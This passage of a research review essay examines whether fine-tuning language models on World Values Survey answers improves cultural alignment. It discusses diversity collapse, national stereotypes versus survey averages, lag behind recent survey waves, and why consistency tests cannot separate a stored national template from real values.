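*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the approach with newer open models and found that some of the gains came from a drop in unusable answers. Before training, about a fifth of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B were unusable because the model ignored the instructions or wrote nonsense. Training on survey answers reduced this share to 15% in the base version, whose score on offensive language rose from 23.8 to 27.2. In the version already tuned to follow instructions, unusable answers fell from 21% to 11%, but the score dropped from 30.0 to 28.0. The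 training taught both versions to answer in the right format, but it probably made the tuned version's judgments worse.

They also tested each culture's version on every other culture's texts. If the Korean version had learned something specifically Korean, it should do best on Korean texts. For each culture, they divided its own version's score by the best score any version achieved on that culture's texts, then averaged the results. The average for the instruction-tuned Llama was 0.76, so a culture's own version scored, on average, about a quarter lower than the best one.

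A high result on this measure is harder to interpret than a low one, because ten identical versions would all tie for best and score a perfect 1. Adding examples of everyday social norms to the survey answers raised the result for all three instruction-tuned models, to 0.89 for Llama. But adding Wikipedia articles as well removed Llama's gain and left the other two models lower than with survey answers alone.

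### Questions the model has not seen

A stricter test is to train a model on some survey questions and test it on others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, did this with Bielik-11B, a Polish model. The five demographic groups whose views on the importance of God the model matched worst were all American. The researchers then trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion, which took less than 14 minutes.

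Afterward, the researchers asked the God question again. They measured alignment by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the group's distribution. The distance fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%. This seems impressive, since the model had learned about Americans' religion from their views on other subjects.

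The results for everyone else suggest that the model simply learned to give higher ratings to all groups. Its match improved for six of the 12 other American groups and worsened for six. It improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups but worsened for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, with an average worsening of 50.2% across all 23. Slovaks rate the importance of God about as highly as Americans do (6.4 and 6.7 out of 10), while the Chinese average is 2.8. After training, the five worst-matched groups were all Chinese people aged 50 or over.

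The same training backfired on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training on five Chinese groups increased its distance from those groups by 13.9%. The study used only one test question, three countries and two trained models, so it can't show how common either outcome is. It does show that a real improvement for the target groups can come from a change that has little to do with them.

Training on whole distributions of answers gives better results. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer to 150 WVS questions in 46 countries. They tested the models on new questions, new countries and both together. Their alignment score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of answers and people's.

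Every model improved. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average score across the tests rose from 0.613 to 0.823. New questions were harder than new countries. The same model scored 0.881 on familiar questions for African countries it had not trained on, but 0.777 on new questions for countries it had trained on.

As a control, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. Llama3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.786, so about 82% of its improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, between 47% and 90% of the improvement remained. Some of these models had mostly learned how survey answers are typically distributed, regardless of country.

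The models also learned something about countries. Before training, naming the right country instead of a wrong one improved the average score by at most 0.014, and one model did slightly worse with the right name. Training increased this benefit in all seven models, to between 0.015 and 0.037. Their predictions still varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found similar transfer for demographic groups. Training on these groups' answer distributions brought four models 32% to 46% closer to people's answers on new topics than the best alternative method, and 39% to 42% closer on a different family of surveys. This transfer is better evidence of learning than a match on the training questions, but the models could still have learned a stereotype, since that would also carry over to new questions.

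### Better alignment, fewer differences between countries

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, asked what else changes when training raises the alignment score. They used six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, 14 countries, including Nigeria and New Zealand, and 31 WVS questions on trust, immigration, religion and politics. For each country, they described 80 real respondents by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and asked the models to answer as them. They trained each model on the individual answers of 20 other respondents per country.

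Their measures both use soft accuracy, which gives partial credit for a near miss. For two answers a and b on an ordered scale, it is:

soft accuracy = 1 − |a − b| / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale, answers one step apart have a soft accuracy of 0.67. If the options have no order, identical answers score 1 and all others 0. The alignment score is the average soft accuracy between the model's answer for a persona and the real respondent's answer, multiplied by 100. Diversity is the average of 1 minus the soft accuracy between the model's answers for two personas from different countries, also multiplied by 100.

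Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma-2) and 11.9 points (Mistral), but the diversity of their answers fell sharply. The table shows each model's alignment before and after training on all 14 countries, along with how often it gave the most common human answer and how many different options it used per question.

| Model | Diversity, before | Diversity, after | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after | Options used, before | Options used, after |
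|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9% | 47.6% | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6% | 56.5% | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6% | 55.6% | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5% | 52.3% | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2% | 54.8% | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | 50.0% | | 3.61 | |

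Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data made little difference to the pattern. Gemma-2 did even worse, with a diversity of 0.5, meaning it gave nearly the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander.

The diversity measure suggests a problem other than the models learning national stereotypes. Suppose 80% of people in country A answer yes to a question, and 70% of people in country B answer no. The table shows how three models would score.

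| What the model does (invented example) | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each persona | 50 | 50 |
| Answers yes for everyone | 55 | 0 |
| Answers yes for A and no for B | 75 | 100 |
| People | 100 | 62 |

If a model learned a separate stereotype for each country, its answers would differ more between countries than people's answers do. The trained models look more like a model that answers yes for every country. Their alignment can rise even as they get worse at telling countries apart, because repeating one popular answer is right more often than varying the answers with little knowledge of each country.

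A model with separate stereotypes for the two countries would also have a diversity of 0 if most people in both had answered yes. Countries must share a majority answer on some of the 31 questions, but countries as different as Nigeria, China and New Zealand are unlikely to share one on nearly all of them. The very low scores are therefore good evidence that the models lost real differences between countries.

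The human figure of 37.9 isn't a fair target because it counts disagreement between individuals as well as differences between countries. Two countries that both split evenly on a yes-or-no question would score 50, even though their averages are the same. A model that made the best possible guess from a short description would score well below people.

Zhang and colleagues also had every model give its single most likely answer. If a trained model had correctly learned that 55% of Nigerians and 65% of Uruguayans would say yes, it would answer yes for both countries, which would hide the difference it had learned. Reading the models' probabilities, as Cao and colleagues did, could show whether such differences remain. The two studies' results may therefore differ because of how they read the answers as well as how they trained the models.

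### Popular answers and safe ones

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse, but neither fits very well. They suggest that the models adopt the majority's answer on some questions and choose cautious answers near the middle on questions with ordered options.

After training, five of the six models gave the most common human answer more often than people did, which supports the majority explanation. But the models still gave other answers 42% to 52% of the time. When asked how often they attend religious services, 39% of people chose the last of seven options, and most trained models moved toward it. Qwen3-4B, trained without the American and Australian answers, mostly chose the first option, which only 6% of people picked.

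Evidence that the trained models choose a cautious middle answer comes from a question about trusting people of another nationality. Nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" for everyone, although 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues argue that the models' answer stands in for the options next to it, since most people chose either that answer or one of those options.

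We can check this by working out the expected soft accuracy of giving each answer to everyone. The reported shares are 53.8%, 26.9% and 15.4%, which leaves 3.9% for "trust completely". For "do not trust very much", the calculation is:

0.269 + ⅔ × (0.538 + 0.154) + ⅓ × 0.039 = 0.743

| Answer given for everyone | Share of people | Expected soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust completely | 3.9% | 0.487 |
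| Trust somewhat | 53.8% | 0.795 |
| Do not trust very much | 26.9% | 0.743 |
| Do not trust at all | 15.4% | 0.513 |

"Trust somewhat" has the smallest average error however the other responses are distributed, because an answer that more than half of people give is always the median. A model that favored safe answers should therefore have chosen it. The training also didn't reward safe answers, because this kind of supervised fine-tuning gives no partial credit for an answer one step away from the target.

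A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the models to have any strategy, is that "do not trust very much" was the most common answer in their training sample. The human shares for this question are exactly what 14, 7, 4 and 1 people out of 26 would produce, so they may come from a small group that differs from that sample. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the training answers by question, so this explanation is only a guess.

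They also propose a cause inside the models. Training may be able to change only a narrow part of a model's internal activity, which would leave too little room to represent many cultures separately. To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons recorded before training were still among the most active afterward.

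They don't claim to have established the cause, which would be hard to do. Training a model to reply with a single number might change which neurons are active, whatever the subject. Taking the same measurement after training on, say, arithmetic questions would help show whether the change has anything to do with culture.

The collapse in diversity does not appear to result from better alignment either. Gemma-2's alignment improved by only about two points, yet it ended with some of the lowest diversity. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between alignment and diversity among the six trained models, though six models are too few to rule one out. All six are small by current standards, and the researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, so larger models or other training methods might do better.

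### Where the spread disappears

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compares several training methods and includes a model with 70 billion parameters. It also measures variation within countries, which Zhang and colleagues did not. The study covers 12 countries and uses 15 WVS questions for training and 6 for testing. The test questions concern the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

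The personas were more detailed than usual, with about 60 words on each respondent's age, religion, trust in others, community life and rough position on both axes of the cultural map. These descriptions revealed part of the answer to two test questions, because the map index behind them uses those questions. Leaving the two questions out did not change the main pattern.

Ziaei measured the "spread kept" by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into Tulu 3, a chat model, and then through training on WVS answers. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya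 and Nigeria.

| Stage | Exact matches | Spread kept, Western countries | Spread kept, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any tuning | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After imitating good replies | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After learning which of two replies people prefer | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After rewards for checkable answers, as in math | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned model, after WVS training | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

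The model's answers lost most of their spread when it learned to imitate good replies, before it trained on any survey. The gap between Western and other countries also first appeared at that stage, and survey training widened it. The base model's answers varied too much, but their distribution was about as close to people's as the survey-trained model's was (Wasserstein distances of 0.52 and 0.55).

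Giving everyone the world's most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, and giving each person their country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time. Even with a description of each person, the best model in the study was right only 57.9% of the time, halfway between the two. Qwen 3.5 9B gained more than 14 points from survey training and ended at about 53%, roughly the same as giving everyone the worldwide answer.

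The effect on Qwen depended on the training method. Without survey training, Qwen kept 0.73 of the spread in human answers. Supervised training on respondents' answers reduced this to 0.68, equally in Western and other countries. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trained the model to prefer a person's own answer to another respondent's, reduced it to 0.62. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers changed almost nothing.

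Another version of reinforcement learning was meant to preserve the distribution of answers, but it reduced the spread to 0.21. It rewarded each answer according to its popularity in the country, so, as with exact matching, the best policy was always to give the most popular answer.

Greedy answering, which always picks the most probable answer, doesn't explain the loss in the models trained with DPO. Sampling Tulu's answers from its probabilities changed only 3.7% of them and raised the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei did not test sampling with supervised training, which Zhang and colleagues used, so Zhang's models may have captured more of the differences than their answers showed.

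Some loss of spread is expected, because even the best guesses from these descriptions would vary less than people's actual answers. Ziaei estimated that such guesses would keep about 0.31 of the human spread on average, which makes Tulu's 0.50 look less alarming. But the figures differ widely by country. Tulu kept 0.11 for Nigeria, where the best guesses would keep 0.31, and 0.16 for Ethiopia, where they would keep 0.38. In the Western countries, Tulu kept around twice as much spread as the best guesses would.

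This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the model failed to use real information about Nigerians. The estimate assumes a forecaster who guesses the average for people with a given description. A forecaster trying to match answers exactly would instead give the most common answer, which could be the same for almost every Nigerian. The test also had only six questions, some of which produce near-agreement in most countries.

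Tulu's answers lost all variation on the question about wife-beating. It answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked, and was right 79% of the time. Respondents' average answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, with wide disagreement in both. GPT-4o gave the same answer for everyone without any survey training, so the cause may be how developers teach chat models to handle moral questions. Qwen was trained with DPO on the same survey answers, and its answers to this question varied about as much as people's, but it was right only 63% of the time.

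## Do models follow surveys or popular images of countries?

Developers rarely train models on survey answers, so most of what a model has learned about Nigeria or Japan probably comes from ordinary text. Some of that text reports survey results, but much of it consists of travel guides, novels, jokes and old business handbooks that describe the typical Nigerian or Japanese person without surveying anyone. If a country's popular image agrees with its survey average, a model that matches one will match both, so it is more informative to test countries where the two differ.

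### How accurate popular images are

In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people to describe the typical member of their own culture. They compared these descriptions with average personality scores from questionnaires that people had filled in about themselves or someone they knew. People within a culture largely agreed about their typical compatriot, but their descriptions did not match the measured averages. Canadians saw the typical Canadian as much less assertive than Americans saw the typical American, although the two countries had nearly the same scores. Wide agreement about a nation's character, whether among people or language models, is therefore poor evidence that the belief is true.

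The survey measurements could also be wrong. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, Steven Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan (2008) compared ratings of conscientiousness with behavior such as walking speed and the accuracy of a country's public clocks. Beliefs about national character predicted this behavior better than people's ratings of themselves did, perhaps because people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out that problem for their value surveys, but a conflict between a survey and a popular image doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

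*Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015) reviewed the evidence and found that beliefs about ethnic groups, and about men and women, often correlate strongly with measured differences, while beliefs about national character mostly do not. Critics such as Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian object that many stereotypes aren't estimates that a survey could confirm. Someone who believes that Japanese people are group-minded has no percentage in mind, and may keep believing it whatever a survey finds.

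### Advice to users in Japan and Nigeria

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of a model following a popular image. The April 2026 study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as being under pressure to accept an arranged marriage or hating a degree that one's parents chose. For each of nine countries, the models received the dilemmas in the local language, then in that language with a sentence such as "I am from Japan", and then in English with the same sentence. American users asked in English without naming their country.

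Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist: family, community and authority come first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The alignment score is the gap between a reply's rating and an "anchor", the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the anchor.

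The average gap was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where all three models had a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models follow an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented.

The table shows the ratings for seven of the countries and each country's average anchor across the ten dilemmas. The study used English as Nigeria's local language.

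| Country | Average anchor | Advice, local language | Advice, local language, country named | Advice, English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |

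Advice to Japanese users scored above the neutral point of 3 in every condition, so it was collectivist only relative to a very high anchor. The paper also describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but by these figures the gaps for Russia (+1.19), China (+1.16) and Brazil (+0.89) are larger than the gap for India, where the advice was close to neutral.

### How the audit built its scale

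The Japanese result depends on the anchors, which the paper calculates as:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Japan's anchor is 5.00, the maximum, on four of the ten dilemmas. Under this formula, that would mean every Japanese respondent gave the most extreme answer, which is not believable. The calculation seems to have used the highest and lowest country averages instead of the highest and lowest possible answers. Advice can't score above 5, so the gap on those four dilemmas can't be positive. If the four anchors were 4.00, Japan's average anchor would fall to 3.71 and its average gap would shrink from −0.43 to −0.03.

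The anchors may also come from the wrong questions. The table compares the audit's labels with the World Values Survey's Wave 7 master questionnaire.

| Question | What the audit takes it to measure | What the questionnaire asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
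| Q71 | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The anchors suggest that this is more than a slip in numbering. If Q45 measured acceptance of divorce, Americans, at 2.10, would accept it less than Indians, at 2.39. In the American data from the World Values Survey (2024), answers on respect for authority average 1.56 on a scale from 1 (good thing) to 3 (bad thing). The formula converts that to 2.13, close to the audit's 2.10 for "divorce".

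Jeripity Venkata checked the Japanese result by dropping the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the gap grew to −0.48. That check doesn't solve the problem, because two of the seven remaining dilemmas have a religion anchor of 5.00, and the other five seem to use confidence in the government or views on business executives.

Comparing advice given with and without the user's country stated provides better evidence, because it needs no anchors. When Japanese users added that they were from Japan, the average rating of the advice fell from 3.90 to 3.63. Naming Brazil or Germany raised it slightly. If the models had followed the audit's survey scale, naming Japan should have made their advice more individualist, but it became less so. The judges may have had stereotypes of their own, but they knew each user's country in both conditions. Each average covers only thirty replies,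 so this is suggestive evidence that the models associate the word "Japan" with a group-minded image.

World Values Survey (2021) data are hard to reconcile with the image of Japan as a society unusually fond of hierarchy. Japanese respondents in 2010 averaged 2.73 on the question about respect for authority, which means most of them thought that more of it would be bad. In the 2017 American survey, 55% thought that more would be good. Translation may explain part of this difference.

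The direction of the Nigerian gap is more certain than its size. The gap would disappear only if Nigeria's average anchor rose to about 3.9, which is higher than Germany's. But the gap isn't evidence that the models follow a popular image. A model that imitated the image of Nigeria as religious and traditional would have given collectivist advice, but these models gave Nigerians much the same individualist advice as Americans, whose advice had an average rating of 4.23. Naming Nigeria lowered the rating by only 0.4. The models seem to have given their usual advice with a small adjustment for the country, which moved the rating toward the survey anchor for Nigeria and away from it for Japan.

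### Where models place forty countries

A model's forecasts are more direct evidence of what it has learned about a country than its advice is. Daryani and colleagues collected forecasts from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus and compared them with 134 national surveys from 40 countries, carried out between about 1999 and 2023.

The models' average errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, compared with 0.40 if every country were placed at the center of the map. Accuracy varied more by country than by model. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Texts in these countries' languages are fairly plentiful online, so a shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the errors. An outdated image of East Asia might explain them, but the size of an error doesn't show whether it lies in the direction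 such an image would predict.

The models also mostly kept countries apart. For each axis, Daryani and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a model's country positions by that of the surveyed positions. A ratio below 1 means the model placed countries too close together. In five of the eight combinations of model and axis, the ratio did not differ significantly from 1. The exceptions were Claude on both axes (0.65 for traditional versus secular-rational values and 0.89 for survival versus self-expression) and Qwen on the second axis (0.77). This is good evidence that models don't treat all countries alike, and it contrasts with the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on survey answers.

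The type of prompt probably matters. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the prompt, but the variation did not preserve the moral differences between countries. A model can have learned how two countries differ but reflect this in its answers only when the prompt names the countries.

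Preserved differences between countries don't show whether models follow surveys or popular images, since popular images of countries also differ. The small average error is stronger evidence that the models' estimates resemble survey results. The models may have learned those results from published WVS findings, and Wightman and colleagues avoided the WVS because of this possibility. If so, a model could recall the figures when asked for percentages but still rely on a popular image when a user asks for advice. Testing this would require giving the same model both tasks for the same countries.

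### Which survey wave a model resembles

National averages change, so even a model that has learned survey results may have learned outdated ones. Many societies have moved toward secular-rational and self-expression values, but at different speeds, and some have reversed direction. Several former Soviet states moved toward traditional and survival values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Daryani and colleagues classified only four of their 40 countries as stable: Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus.

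For the other 36, when the question named no year, the survey wave closest to the model's answer was older than the latest wave by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

This measure would show a lag even if the models were up to date, so a lag of about five years doesn't establish that they are out of date. A model's answers can only be matched to the latest survey wave or an earlier one, so any matching error counts as a delay. Nigeria's surveys took place in 2000, 2012 and 2018, so picking one at random would give an average lag of (18 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 8 years. Across the 36 countries, a random choice would pick the latest wave about 30% of the time. Claude's answers were closest to that wave for 36% of countries, GPT's for 42%, Gemini's for 56% and Qwen's for 58%.

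The errors' direction only partly supports a lag. Most countries moved toward self-expression, so an outdated model should place them too low on that axis. GPT, Claude and Qwen instead placed them too high, by 0.04 to 0.12, and Gemini showed no bias. On the other axis, every model except Qwen placed countries about 0.05 too far toward tradition, which is consistent with a lag.

Averaged over all 36 countries, each model was closest to the latest wave, though Claude was nearly as close to the one before (0.180 against 0.184). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* also found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 best matched the latest of three waves, but it compared waves only for countries whose latest answers the models matched fairly well, which favors the latest wave. It scored alignment as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the model's and people's answers,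 rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### How well models reproduce change

Daryani and colleagues gave models both the country and the survey year to test whether their answers reflect how countries have changed. The answers usually moved in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. In the ten countries with a clear trend, the median share of the change that models captured ranged from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. The four stable countries moved by a median of 0.097 in the surveys and by 0.113 to 0.170 in the models' answers.

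These figures suggest that the models partly apply one general pattern of modernization to every country. A model could get the direction of change right for most countries this way without using any information about their individual histories, so the researchers also tested timing. For each period between survey waves, they compared the direction of the model's step with that of the surveyed step, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Then they shuffled the model's steps among the periods and measured again.

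Suppose a country first becomes more secular and later moves toward self-expression. A model that moves it equally toward both in each period scores 0.71 even if its steps are swapped, so its steps don't show which change came first. A model with the right steps scores 1 in the right order and 0 when they are swapped.

Gemini did better by 0.123 when its steps were in the right order than when they were shuffled. Claude did better by 0.085, which is only just distinguishable from zero. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, where the test works better, GPT's results also showed some signs of correct timing. Qwen's showed none, although it had captured the most change in countries with clear trends. Its larger movements seem to come mostly from moving countries along the same path.

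Reversals are harder to reproduce from a general story about a country. Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had all reversed sharply in the surveys, giving 24 combinations of country and model. A reversal counted as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey wave and its two steps around the turn were together at least half as long as the surveyed ones. Seven combinations met the first condition, but only four met both: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude also reversed Zimbabwe's direction at the right wave, but covered only 19% of the surveyed distance.

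Even seven sharp turns are weak evidence of historical knowledge, because steps in random directions would produce a turn of at least 120 degrees a third of the time, or in eight of 24 cases. But the models' steps tended to continue in one direction, which makes sharp turns rarer, so some of the seven may reflect real knowledge.

A model can capture some of how Japan changed while being wrong about where it stands. Claude placed Japan 0.47 from its latest position, further than any other model did, but came closest to reproducing the size of its reversal.

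### When the target moves

A fixed national target rewards a model for standing still. Suppose a country moves 0.15 units in a straight line between surveys in 2018 and 2028. This is a modest pace, since the researchers' threshold for calling a country stable was 0.13 per decade. One model matches the 2018 survey exactly and never changes, while another follows the country perfectly. In 2028, their errors would be:

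| Model in 2028 (invented example) | Distance from the 2018 survey | Distance from the 2028 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its 2018 position | 0 | 0.15 |
| Follows the country | 0.15 | 0 |

Until the new survey appears, researchers can use only the middle column. They would praise the first model for its lasting alignment and might report that the second had drifted. By 2028, the first model's error would be about as large as Gemini's average error today, even though the model had not changed.

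This may already affect scores. A question about adults living in Nigeria that gives no year is about the present, but the latest survey used to score it dates from 2018. At the same pace, eight years of change would amount to 0.12 units, a large part of the models' average error. Some of the measured error could therefore be change that no survey has yet recorded. But the models are probably not picking up much of that change. Naming the year of the latest survey left their average errors almost unchanged, at 0.15 to 0.23, which suggests that they barely distinguish between the present and the survey year.

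Researchers could instead train models to match the differences between countries. Countries have largely kept their positions relative to one another since the 1980s, so a model trained to reproduce the gap between Nigeria and Germany would go out of date more slowly than one trained on Nigeria's position alone. But a model couldn't learn what Nigerians think today from the gap alone, and this approach would fail for any country whose values reverse direction while other countries' values continue as before.

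## Can consistency distinguish a stereotype from a value?

A model that kept giving Nigeria's 2018 averages would do very well on tests of durability, but a fixed stereotype also lasts. This leads to the following argument:

1. Durability tests reward a model for giving the same answer when the wording, language or task changes, or when someone argues with it.
2. A stored national template, meaning one fixed answer per country and question, gives the same answer under all these changes.
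3. So a model with nothing more than a stored template can pass.
4. A test that such a model can pass does not, by itself, show that a model's values have changed.

An ordinary computer program illustrates the second premise. It stores a table of national survey averages, identifies which question someone is asking and about which country, and returns the matching number. Rewording or translating the question doesn't change the answer, as long as the program still recognizes the question. Arguing doesn't change it either, because the program uses only the question and the country. Its answers about Nigeria would be consistent, but nobody would say it holds Nigerian values.

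Suppose the Nigerian average on whether abortion is justifiable is 2.0 out of 10. We can compare a model that consistently repeats a stereotype of Nigerians with one that steadily holds a view found among a minority of Nigerians, and with one that answers erratically.

| Respondent (invented example) | Original question | Reworded | Translated | After an argument | Gap between highest and lowest | Distance of its average from 2.0 |
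|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with stored answers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with a steady minority view | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Erratic model | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The program is as consistent as the minority-view model, and it matches the average as closely as the erratic model, whose errors cancel out. A researcher who required both consistency and a match would conclude that only the program had durable Nigerian values.

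Passing a consistency test is still informative, because a model that answers erratically is unlikely to pass. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a model's match is an accident of the prompt, a 40% chance that it comes from a stored template, and a 20% chance that the model has acquired the values. If the chances of passing in these three cases are 5%, 100% and 90%, a pass changes the researcher's estimates to about 3%, 67% and 30%. The estimate for acquired values rises only because an accident has become so unlikely, and it falls slightly relative to the estimate for a template.

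The last probability of passing is below 100% because someone who thinks about a question sometimes has good reason to change their answer. For example, a translation may change what the question describes, and the program would not detect that change.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, note that even a method that assigned equal probability to every answer, whatever the question, would be perfectly robust, though its results would be meaningless. They therefore also check whether a model's measured values respond to relevant context, such as a persona's country, and whether they predict how the model rates actions. The program would easily pass the first check, since it looks up whichever country it is given, but it could not pass the second because it doesn't rate actions.

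### Memorized survey results

A language model that had memorized the survey could come close to being this program. The data are easy to obtain. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) uses a version of Wave 7 with 94,728 participants from 64 countries and territories. With 290 common questions, a full table of national averages would have at most 290 × 64 = 18,560 entries, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model.

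The file is probably hard to learn from because its rows are strings of numbers. Models are more likely to have learned the results from articles and reports that describe them in words. But the models that Daryani and colleagues tested can't have just been reproducing the results, or they would have placed countries much more accurately. They may still have memorized well-known figures, such as the importance of God in Nigeria, and filled in the rest from a general impression.

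Researchers could test for memorization by comparing a model's errors on published survey questions with its errors on equally difficult questions from a survey conducted after its training ended. Much larger errors on the new survey would suggest memorization. Similar errors would be evidence against memorization but not against a stereotype, because a model can also apply a stereotype to new questions.

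### Are the answers consistent in the first place?

The argument so far assumes that models can pass durability tests, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Researchers who used different formats could therefore place the same model near different countries.

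They also tested values indirectly, by having models judge job applicants. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters in two opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the rewritten letters. The table shows how much four changes in procedure affected the average ratings. Where a procedure had three versions, the effect is the standard deviation of their averages.

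| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each alone | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| Using a scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| Answering as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

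A person who has to give reasons may notice something she had missed, so a different rating is not necessarily a fault. A rating that changes when the answer options are reversed is better evidence of inconsistency, because the question is still the same.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values the lives of some nationalities above others. GPT-4o again favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. They conclude that the method produced the ranking. That seems right, but GPT-4o's answers may still have been consistent, since someone who values all lives equally will pick a side only when there is no neutral option.

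The models did badly when asked to answer for particular countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Another country's survey results would therefore usually have matched Nigerian opinion better than a model answering as a Nigerian. Part of the gap may arise because a model has to choose one option, while a national average can fall between two.

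A match on a few dimensions is also weak evidence about the rest. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only a few of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups resembled those based on all six only slightly more than chance would predict. This was true of both the published human scores and the models' answers.

All five models are now out of date. Shen and colleagues also found that wording and option order had large effects on answers to 206 WVS questions, but the larger models they tested were more consistent, so current models may be too. If so, the argument about stored templates becomes more important, because a consistent model is easier to mistake for one with lasting values.

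### Wrong from the start, then stable

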